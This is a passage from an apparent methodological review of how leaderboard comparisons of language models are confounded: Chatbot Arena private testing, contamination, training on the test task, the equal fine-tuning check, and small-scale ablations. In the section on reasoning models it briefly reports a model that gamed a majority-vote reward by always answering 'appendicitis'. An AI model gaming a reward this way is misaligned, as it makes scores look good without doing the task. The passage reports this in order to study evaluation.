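Several researchers doubt that contamination is the full explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards also improved some Llama and QwQ models. They also dispute the explanation based on GRPO's limit, which in their analysis makes a model more confident but gives it no useful information. They propose that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also emphasises prior skill, citing puzzles on which models did well with no sign of contamination.

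Oertell, Zhan and colleagues attribute the effect to the choice of algorithm. With random rewards, simpler methods left performance flat, while GRPO could raise or lower it considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the size of the gains, because the starting scores may be too low. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the score a model can reach with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Wu and colleagues similarly found that much of Qwen's apparent gain disappeared when they measured it against the base model's score without the official chat template, which the base model handled badly.

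The most recent reply, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more task-focused data. The researchers trained both on the same answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards, in 16 pairs of runs. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The quality of the answers can't explain this difference, because both checkpoints learned from the same ones. Memory of the test questions is also an unlikely explanation, because the problems were newly generated, although the task-focused data may have included similar ones.

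The debate remains open, and several of these explanations could be partly right. The same training method can have very different effects on different base models, which is the most important point for anyone comparing methods on a leaderboard. The OLMo experiment also shows that a single run can be very misleading. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, its best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points.

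### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can distort leaderboards in the same way by publishing only their best results. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 models and about two million of these comparisons. It found that the site's operators let a few companies test many versions in private and withdraw any scores the companies didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

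Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions of a model, and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, but its rating will still tend to be too high. Rating the winner only on fresh votes would remove the inflation.

Selective publication biases comparisons, and adding more models to the leaderboard doesn't remove the bias. If companies with more compute also test more private versions, comparisons based on their published ratings will overstate the benefit of compute.

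Companies also get unequal amounts of data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can train on this data. In a controlled experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that training on the data can raise scores on similar tests, but not how much any company gained from it.

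The operators had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without telling the developers, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. This makes ratings less reliable because a retired model's rating rests on old votes, which involved different opponents and prompts from those that newer models face.

Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. In November 2024, the researchers asked the operators about unequal treatment. The next month, the operators promised in a published policy to show models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues report that disparities continued. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but they want the operators to publish every result permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

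### What statistical corrections can fix

Clustered standard errors deal with overstated precision. Suppose researchers measure a tuning method's effect on scores in four equally large model families and find average gains of 8, 2, 1 and 1 points, or 3 overall. With 1,500 models in total and a standard deviation of 10 points in their gains, treating the models as independent gives a 95% interval of 2.5 to 3.5. Clustering, which in this simple case means treating each family's average as one observation, gives −2.4 to 8.4. It leaves the estimate at 3, so any bias remains. The usual formulas for clustered errors are also unreliable with so few families, and the interval will still be too narrow if models in different families learned from the same teacher.

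Family fixed effects remove one source of bias by giving each family its own starting level, as Sloth does. If the models in a family share a base, this removes any influence of the base that is equal for all of them, so fixed effects can't estimate the benefit of the pretraining data the models share. They also don't remove the effects of differences between the teams that tune the models.

Fixed effects also usually estimate a single average effect for all families. In the example, the average gain of 3 points is too high for three of the families and far too low for the fourth. König and colleagues note that combining families gives more data but the result may not apply to any particular recipe, while estimating a separate effect for each family requires more data per family.

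Matching compares each model that used a method with a similar one that didn't, such as one with the same base model, similar compute and a similar release date. Models without a close match are left out, so the result applies only to the kinds of model that remain. Researchers can match only on what developers disclose. Matching also requires what König and colleagues call exchangeability, which means that the two groups would have had the same average score if both had used the method, or if neither had. Observational data alone can't confirm this. König and colleagues note that AI researchers have made surprisingly little use of methods that adjust for confounders, and suspect that missing data is part of the reason.

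Sensitivity analysis measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result. Suppose models trained on a lot of code score 5 points higher than models trained on little, and careful data filtering, which nobody recorded, adds 10 points. To account for the whole gap, careful filtering would have to be 50 percentage points more common among the code-heavy models, since 0.5 × 10 = 5. Researchers can then judge whether such a large difference is plausible, but they can't determine from the calculation whether it exists.

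Linguists have two further ways to correct for shared ancestry. The first is to keep only a few languages from each family. Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022) argue in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* that this discards most of the data and still doesn't make the remaining languages independent. The second is to keep every language and include the family tree in the statistical analysis. The second method would be harder to apply to AI models because a model can have several ancestors. Developers sometimes merge two models or tune one on another's outputs, often without disclosing it.

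None of these corrections can recover the scores that developers withdrew or the models they never released. Researchers can calculate how poor the missing results would have to be to overturn a conclusion, but they need records from developers and leaderboard operators to find out how poor the results were.

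## Training towards the test and the equal fine-tuning check

Even if developers published every result, leaderboard comparisons could still mislead, because developers prepare their models for the tests to different degrees. Some of this preparation is contamination, where the training data contains a benchmark's own questions or answers. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which introduces a new set of software engineering tasks, OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or the exact problem text for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

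Training on the test task means using training data or formats that resemble a benchmark's task, but not the benchmark's own questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) introduced the term and gives examples from published training recipes. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their data mixtures by testing which ones did best on benchmarks, which can favour test-like text even if nobody intends it.

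Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider training towards the test cheating, and compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. But it confounds attempts to tell whether a newer recipe made models more capable. Writing new or secret questions doesn't remove this confounder, because developers can still train on questions of the same kind.

### Older and newer models at equal compute

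The team tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and fitted the formula

score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r.

C is pretraining compute, r is the score from random guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. A model stays at the guessing level until its log compute passes the threshold c, and then its score rises linearly with log compute. θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

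This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. In the first version of the study, from July 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 53 models and found leads of about 7 and 17 points. They chose November 2023 because technical reports began to mention test-like training data around then. Moving the date to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data and tested them again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved much more than newer ones, often rising ten points or more from chance. Afterward, the two groups differed by about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

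Equal tuning also changed how model families compared. Before it, Qwen 1.5 beat Llama 2 at every level of compute, and no Pythia model did better than guessing on MMLU. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve. The gain since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute shrank to about a sixth. Some of what is counted as algorithmic progress in growth accounting, and some of the rise in the capability boundary for mathematics, may therefore come from test preparation.

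### Creating the gap on purpose

The disappearance of the gap suggests that newer models had led because they were better prepared for the test. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to reproduce the gap among older models. In the first version of the study, they randomly split these models into two groups and fine-tuned one group on the test task. That group then led by about as much as newer models had, and fine-tuning both groups removed the lead.

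The final version compared older models with tuned copies of themselves. Each copy has the same pretraining as its original, so this is a cleaner experiment than randomly splitting a few dozen models, which can easily put better ones in one group. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Further tuning of both copies and originals reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark. These experiments show that training on the test task can cause a gap the size of the one observed between newer and older models, but they don't show that it caused that gap.

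### Changing the format of the questions

More direct evidence comes from asking the same questions in two ways. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. In the "cloze" format, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The Open LLM Leaderboard used multiple choice for MMLU and cloze for ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. The table shows the gap in points between newer and older models in each format.

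| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. If newer models had led on MMLU because they had memorised its questions or knew more facts, they would probably have led in the cloze format too. The results suggest that they were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions. However, cloze scores may miss some differences in knowledge, because they also depend on how natural each option sounds.

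### Sudden jumps in ability

Scores on MMLU and GSM8K also show emergence, as did scores on the tasks that Ruan and colleagues studied. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during tuning and fitted the threshold c each time. They also measured how well a straight line in log compute fitted the scores.

| Tuning examples | Compute at which MMLU scores start to rise (FLOPs) | Variation explained by a straight line |
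|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The threshold fell from roughly the scale of Pythia-6.9B to that of Pythia-410M. GSM8K showed the same pattern, though it took 320,000 examples to bring the threshold down from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The compute at which an ability appears therefore depends on how much similar material the models have been trained on, as well as on the task itself.

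Other researchers had attributed emergence to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit to a model that is getting closer to the right answer. They recommended the Brier score, which does. But the jump on multiple-choice MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. Switching to the cloze format did make the curves smoother.

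### What the adjustment assumes

Suppose a score is the sum of a model's ability and its preparation for the test. An older model has an ability of 40 and a preparation of 2, and a newer one has an ability of 42 and a preparation of 10, so they score 42 and 52. If fine-tuning raises the preparation of both to 12, they score 52 and 54. The remaining gap of 2 points is the difference in ability, and the other 8 points of the original gap came from preparation.

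The equal fine-tuning check works only if the gains from preparation have a limit and the tuning is long enough to reach it. If tuning simply added 5 points to each model's score, a 10-point gap between two models would remain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues take the fact that the older models caught up as evidence that the tuning was long enough.

They also assume that tuning a finished base model has much the same effect as including test-like data in its pretraining. To check this, they trained a classifier to tell older and newer models apart by their compute and scores. It was right 65% of the time using MMLU scores and 74% using GSM8K scores. After they tuned only the older models, its accuracy fell to 52% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The MMLU result is weak support because the classifier wasn't much better than chance before the tuning.

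Under these assumptions, the team estimated how much of the newer models' lead at equal compute came through preparation and how much came through other routes. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Benchmark | Lead due to preparation (points) | Lead due to anything else (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.1 (1.8) | −0.4 (0.9) |
| GSM8K | 16.8 (3.2) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The estimate of zero for GSM8K has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real advantage of about 6 points, which developers would consider large.

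Comparing models at equal compute can also hide a real improvement. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B and used a similar amount of pretraining compute, but it takes far less compute to run. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, a small model trained on so many tokens should do somewhat worse than a larger one trained with the same compute. Llama 3 8B performs about as well, which suggests that something besides test preparation may have improved.

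### Could tuning erase a real advantage?

Equal fine-tuning might close the gap between newer and older models by damaging the newer ones. The standard learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a model, did at first lower the scores of some newer models (Gemma 7B, two OLMo models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2), so the researchers used a lower rate for these. They then gave the newer models an advantage on MMLU by choosing the best of five learning rates for each, while the older models kept their original rates. The newer models' estimated lead moved only from −0.5 to 0.5 points, so damage is unlikely to explain the result.

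A harder objection is that tuning can teach the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose a developer makes its model better at arithmetic by finding clearer mathematical text for pretraining. If an evaluator then tunes every model on 600,000 mathematics problems, the other models learn the same arithmetic and the gap closes, even though the first model was better before the tuning because of its developer's choice of data.

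This objection is stronger for GSM8K than for MMLU. The MMLU tuning data consists largely of reading comprehension questions (Wang and Heckel, 2026, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*), so it probably taught the models little law or medicine. The cloze results for MMLU, which involve no tuning, also point to preparation. GSM8K has no equivalent check, and it isn't clear how to separate learning to answer school mathematics questions from learning mathematics.

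Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that models with more compute still did better after tuning, and the formula accounted for 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. But the objection is about smaller differences that come from better data or methods, and a clear effect of compute doesn't show that those remain after tuning.

#### When a gap remains

The team also tested the models on five benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They reused the tuned models and did not adapt the tuning data to the new tests.

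| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before tuning (points) | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest problems | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

GPQA and MuSR are the most informative cases. Hugging Face chose them partly because contamination was unlikely, since access to GPQA's questions is restricted and MuSR was new. Newer models still led on both, but giving older and newer models the same fine-tuning removed nearly all of the lead.

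A significant lead remained on MMLU-Pro and MATH. The researchers suggest that the tuning data didn't match these tests well enough. For example, most of the tuning questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead after tuning fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

A remaining gap could also be a real difference in ability, and researchers can't tell the two apart with this method. If they keep improving the tuning data until the gap disappears, they will tend to conclude that preparation explains the whole gap. Deciding in advance which tuning data is good enough would prevent this.

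### What happens to rankings

If uneven preparation distorts scores, it should also make benchmarks disagree about which models are best. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families, with no model larger than 14 billion parameters. They tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 tuned models.

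Kendall's tau measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 without tuning to 0.76 with it, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Showing the untuned models five worked examples in the prompt, which takes much less compute than tuning, raised the average only to 0.61.

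Most of this agreement is about large differences between models. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tau rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still disagreed about which model was better in more than a third of pairs.

The study also provides the best evidence against the idea that tuning creates its own ranking. Before tuning the models, Zhang and colleagues measured their loss on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers, all written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, the ranking by this loss agreed well with the benchmark rankings after tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. Tuning therefore seems to reveal differences that were already there. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51, which the researchers think is because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text. Differences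 in model size probably explain much of the 0.78, so this evidence also doesn't settle whether smaller advantages from good data survive tuning.

#### The general factor after equal tuning

Equal tuning strengthened the general factor. The first principal component accounted for 70% of the variance before tuning and 86% after, and for the Qwen models alone its share rose from 74% to 93%. Some of the smaller dimensions in earlier factor studies may therefore reflect which tests developers had prepared for rather than separate abilities. This could partly explain the component on which Claude models stood out in Epoch AI's data.

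The result also counts against the argument that the general factor arises because rich developers prepared their models for every test. If that were so, equal preparation should have weakened the correlations between scores, but it strengthened them. Developers' budgets could still create the general factor by paying for more compute, since the first component rises with pretraining compute, which varies more than 5,000-fold among the models with published token counts.

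### Reasoning models

Wang and Heckel applied the idea to models that developers had tuned to reason through mathematics problems. Ordinary tuning data is poorly suited to this. When they tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its MATH-500 scores varied by more than 16 points. An evaluator could therefore change the result of a comparison by choosing different data.

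Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and almost no training data. First, the model is trained on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format. Then it is trained on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, and earns a reward when its answer matches the most common one among its 32 attempts at the question. The first step can be essential. Without it, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers on a medical benchmark, because always giving the same answer guarantees the reward.

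Tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model, according to their developers. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same fine-tuning, the gap almost disappeared. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a much stronger model's answers, kept its lead. The researchers conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task, but that learning from a stronger model can improve reasoning itself.

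This conclusion is less secure than the one about MMLU. The second step rewards a model for giving its most common answer, which Shao and colleagues had already found to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score sharply. The supposedly neutral preparation is therefore much like the training that some of the tuned models had already had, and equal scores afterwards may only show that the base model caught up through similar training. Wang and Heckel saw a similar pattern with Llama models, so a peculiarity of Qwen is less likely to be the full explanation. They also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

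Training on the test questions looks like contamination, so the researchers checked for it by training on half of MATH-500 and testing on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same. This rules out a benefit from training on those particular questions, but Qwen could still have memorised both halves during pretraining.

### Agents and closed models

Majority voting doesn't work for writing code, because two correct programs can look quite different. Wang and Heckel also haven't extended their method to agents. Evaluators could instead tune every model on the same records of agents at work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) does this for two models, tuning both on the same 430,000 or so records before testing them on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Doing this for a whole leaderboard would be harder. As *ExpertCrowd-SWE* points out, an agent's score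 also depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, so the evaluator would have to equalise that too.

Equal tuning might also discourage developers from preparing for tests. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model this as a game in which developers gain from a higher rank but must spend effort to prepare. They prove that ordinary leaderboards generally have no stable outcome, since a developer just behind a rival can always overtake it with a little more effort. If the evaluator tunes every model before testing, developers gain much less from further preparation.

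For example, suppose e units of preparation add 10 × (1 − 2^(−e)) points, and model A is one point more capable than model B. Without common tuning, B's developer can overtake A with about 0.15 units. If the evaluator has already given both models three units, B needs another 2.3, about 15 times as much. With four units, B can't catch up at all, because preparation never adds more than ten points. In a case study on a real benchmark, Chen, Zhang and Hardt found that after 3,000 steps of common tuning, a developer would need at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. However, their proof depends on the assumption that tuning affects only preparation and leaves each model's capability fixed, and the erasure objection is to that assumption.

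The method also takes a lot of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 GPU-hours for tuning, compared with 400 for testing. Many newer benchmarks come without training data, and if a developer has prepared its model with private data that nobody else can match, tuning the other models on public data may not close the gap.

The check's greatest limitation is that evaluators must be able to fine-tune the models, which many companies don't allow for their closed models. Evaluators therefore can't apply the check to most of the models at the top of current leaderboards. Outsiders can still test whether a closed model's lead depends on the format of the questions, but a cloze test requires the probabilities the model assigns to each option, which the company may not reveal.

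## Controlled training experiments

Equal fine-tuning is a small experiment on models that other people have already trained. König and colleagues point out that it changes the question from how pretraining affects capability to how well the finished model adapts to a test. To measure the effect of pretraining itself, researchers have to pretrain their own models, and the standard method is an ablation.

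### What assigning the ingredient achieves

In the invented example of twenty models, the code-heavy ones led by 12 points although code had no effect, because laboratories with more compute also used more code. Suppose one team trains two models with the same architecture, size, settings and number of tokens, but gives one of them much more code. The team chooses which model gets the code, so the amount no longer depends on the developer, training date or budget. These are the same for both models, as are influences that nobody recorded, such as the engineers' skill, so none of them can explain a difference in the scores.

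The causal effect of the code is the gap between the two recipes, averaged over random differences between runs, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the data. König and colleagues define such effects for one recipe, and the same change may have a larger or smaller effect in another.

Both models train on the same number of tokens so that the comparison doesn't mix the effect of code with that of extra compute. The result still depends on what replaces the code in the other model's training data, such as web pages or books.

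### Unequal tuning

A new method can outperform an old one in an ablation because its inventors tuned its settings carefully and left the old method with poor ones. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, studied this problem in optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Inventors of new optimizers had claimed that theirs trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. But in a widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. After the researchers tuned all eleven optimizers thoroughly, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters even the fastest was only about 1.1 times as fast.

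A comparison between two training methods can be unfair even when both use the same settings. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, works best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them. Base models can also need different settings. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a Llama model solved 2.2% of the test problems within 16 attempts when fine-tuned with a learning rate chosen for Qwen, and 9.8% when fine-tuned with a lower rate.

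Results also depend on when they are measured. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as this happens. Comparisons made partway through training may therefore not hold at the end, including those from Liu and colleagues' 460-million-parameter runs, which stopped a tenth of the way through their schedule.

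Even carefully tuned experiments can disagree. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Muon beat the optimizer Mars, while Semenov and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that Semenov's team processed much less text in each training step, which favours Mars. If so, each result may be right for its own setup.

### Too few runs and too many tests

Two training runs of the same recipe rarely get exactly the same score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2 × √2 = 2.8 points. A change that really adds one point will then appear to lower the score more than a third of the time. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half a point would take 32 runs of each recipe.

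Published gains sometimes disappear when researchers repeat a run. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) attributes an apparent gain from reinforcement learning to "a lucky training seed" (a seed is the number that starts a run's random choices), because the gain vanished in a replication with six seeds. Software bugs can also hide variation between runs. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that a bug made the training software ignore the seed, so supposedly independent runs came out identical. After Li fixed the bug, the standard deviation reached 2 points in some cases.

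Leaving out failed runs biases results. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%. But for some of the earliest copies, it failed to help on some random seeds, and the paper reports only the runs that worked. The method can therefore achieve a 16-point gain at that stage, but its average gain is smaller.

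A researcher who chooses the test after seeing the results can often decide which method wins. Li compared five post-training methods on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the best method led the worst by 19.3 points. On MATH, the range was only half a point, which is within chance for 5,000 problems. The method that came last on GSM8K came second on MATH. Even a change with no effect has a 40% chance of showing a "significant" difference, at the usual 5% level, on at least one of ten independent tests.

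Li corrected for multiple comparisons when testing DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, against 19 variants. The best variant beat the original by 4.1 points, with a p-value of 0.013. That would be significant for a single planned comparison, but with 19 comparisons the p-value had to be below 0.0026. None of the variants was significantly better than the original, and one, SimPO, was 11.5 points worse. With five runs per version, the experiment could have missed a real gain of a few points. Li also used the same learning rate for every method, so SimPO's poor result may partly reflect an unsuitable learning rate.

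### Choosing data with small runs

Developers can't afford to test every dataset at full size, so they run ablations on small models and assume that the dataset that works best for those will also be best for a large one. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 collections of text, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds for each combination. The collections included well-known datasets, mixtures of them, versions with different quality filters, and versions of Dolma without its code or without its Reddit posts. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter.

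The 25 collections form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the collection that did better with small models also did better with 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Results from 150-million-parameter models predicted the better collection about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training these smaller models took about 2% as much compute as training the 1-billion-parameter models, because compute grows with the square of model size when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed.

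An error rate of one in five is less serious than it sounds, because it counts a mistake between two nearly equal collections the same as a mistake between the best and the worst. Some of the "right" answers are also uncertain, since the largest models' scores varied by up to 2 points between seeds for some collections, and averaging three runs doesn't remove all of that variation.

Prediction accuracy depended heavily on the test. Small models could predict the better collection for ARC Easy with very little compute, but for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained versions of the largest models. Measuring the probability that a small model gives to the correct answer often worked better than counting correct answers. This raised the share of correct predictions for two coding benchmarks from near chance to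 about 80%, but it didn't help with two mathematics benchmarks.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small model sizes and extrapolating to the largest. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size. This is surprising because a ranking at one size can't show that one collection will overtake another as models grow.

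### How data quality changes the slope

Overtaking was common in a larger study of data quality. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 datasets from the same web pages. They made 14 by filtering, for example by removing offensive pages or duplicates, and the other nine by having a language model rewrite some or all of the text. They then trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted the formula

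L(N, D) = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

for each dataset. The exponents α and β determine how steeply the loss falls as the developer adds parameters N or tokens D, and A and B set the level from which it falls. Earlier researchers had found that a new architecture mainly changes A and B (although Transformers and LSTMs differed in their exponents too). Ardalani and colleagues found that better data changes the exponents as well, so its benefit depends on scale.

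They also found that datasets with a higher exponent, which makes the loss fall faster with scale, tend to have a higher A or B, which raises the loss. The loss curves of two such datasets can therefore cross. Suppose that at 10²⁰ FLOPs the removable part of the loss is 0.50 with dataset X and 0.55 with dataset Y, and that each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 10% with X and 15% with Y. At 10²¹ FLOPs, X is still better (0.45 versus 0.47), but at 10²⁴, Y is better (0.29 versus 0.33). A developer who ran ablations only at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs would choose the wrong dataset for a model trained with 10²⁴.

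The fitted numbers are less certain than the general finding. In 59% of the combinations of training set and test text that the researchers checked, the standard fit put E close to zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text almost perfectly. An error in E also makes the other fitted constants wrong. When the researchers added a penalty that kept E near a theoretical estimate, the share of such failures fell to 3%, and the same broad differences between datasets remained. They also used one peak learning rate for every model, so some differences in slope could arise because certain datasets or model sizes needed a different rate.

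Their estimates of compute savings deserve more caution. They estimated that removing exact duplicates made training 100 times as efficient, although it cut the data by only 17%. They estimated that removing near-duplicates as well saved another factor of 10. Together these should give a factor of 1,000, but the paper reports 300. The researchers extrapolated these figures from curves extended far beyond the models they had trained, and perhaps read the curves at different points.

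### From small models to large ones

König and colleagues call small models of this kind proxies. A proxy experiment is a real experiment, so it can establish a causal effect in small models, and training more of them makes the estimate more precise. But no number of small models can establish that the effect will be the same in a large model. Checking that requires training at least a few larger models.

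Small proxy models have sometimes predicted the performance of larger models very well. König and colleagues cite DeepSeek's researchers, who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Predictions of pretraining loss are the most reliable, as long as the data mixture stays the same. Predictions across different recipes fail more often. König and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who showed that changing other training settings can reverse which of two datasets is better. And if small models can't do a task at all, researchers can't use them to learn what improves performance on it.

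DataDecide looks more encouraging than the study of data quality partly because the two scales it compares are closer together. Magnusson and colleagues trained models at both 150 million and 1 billion parameters, a step that multiplies compute by about 50. Llama 3.1 405B used about 50,000 times as much compute as their largest models, so a success rate of 80% over the smaller step gives little assurance about the larger one.

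Researchers can also keep the full-sized model and simplify the change they make or the outcome they measure, but the experiment may then measure the wrong thing. In privacy research, for example, they often fine-tune a finished model on some documents several times instead of including them once in pretraining. According to König and colleagues, this exaggerates how much private text a model would reveal, because models tend to forget what they saw once, early in pretraining. Estimating a benchmark score from a small part of the benchmark can also fail for the best models, which are often the ones developers care about most.

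### Post-training several base models

Post-training takes little enough compute that researchers can run it on larger models. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked answers. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned hundreds of models this way, then trained them with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They started from Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B, and averaged the results over seven mathematics benchmarks.

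Training on more worked answers had very different effects on different models. Mistral's scores rose both before and after reinforcement learning. Qwen's scores also rose substantially before reinforcement learning, but its final scores stayed the same, and they fell when it was trained repeatedly on the same answers. In one set of experiments with Llama, the score after supervised fine-tuning accounted for only 43% of the variation in the final score. A model's leaderboard score partway through post-training may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will perform after further training.

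These experiments show what each procedure does to each base model, but not why the base models respond differently, because the experimenters didn't control how the models differ. Qwen3 4B differs from Mistral NeMo 12B in size, data, architecture and developer, and any of these could be responsible. Adding more base models would help, but the comparison between them would still be observational. The same limit applies to the experiments in which training with random rewards helped Qwen far more than Llama.

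Li avoided some of these differences by using four sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5. SimPO was the worst of the five non-reinforcement methods at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% on GSM8K and supervised fine-tuning scored 76.4%. Li attributes the reversal to model size. But with a grader that was more lenient about answer format, SimPO's score at 7 billion was 4.9 points lower and supervised fine-tuning's was 3.9 points higher. That would leave them at about 80.9% and 80.3%, so almost all of SimPO's lead seems to come from answer format.

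The comparison also varies both the method and the training data. Supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's own answers, while SimPO and the other preference methods used pairs of answers that the model had written. Comparing the 20 versions of DPO is a cleaner test of method.

### Interactions between ingredients

Bansal and colleagues found that the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on what the model learned earlier. They pretrained two more models, one with 10 billion extra tokens rich in mathematics and one with four times as many parameters. The larger model scored higher on MATH but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the original did. The model with the extra tokens gained much more. An ablation of reinforcement learning on any one of these models would therefore have given a result that was correct for that model but did not hold for all three.

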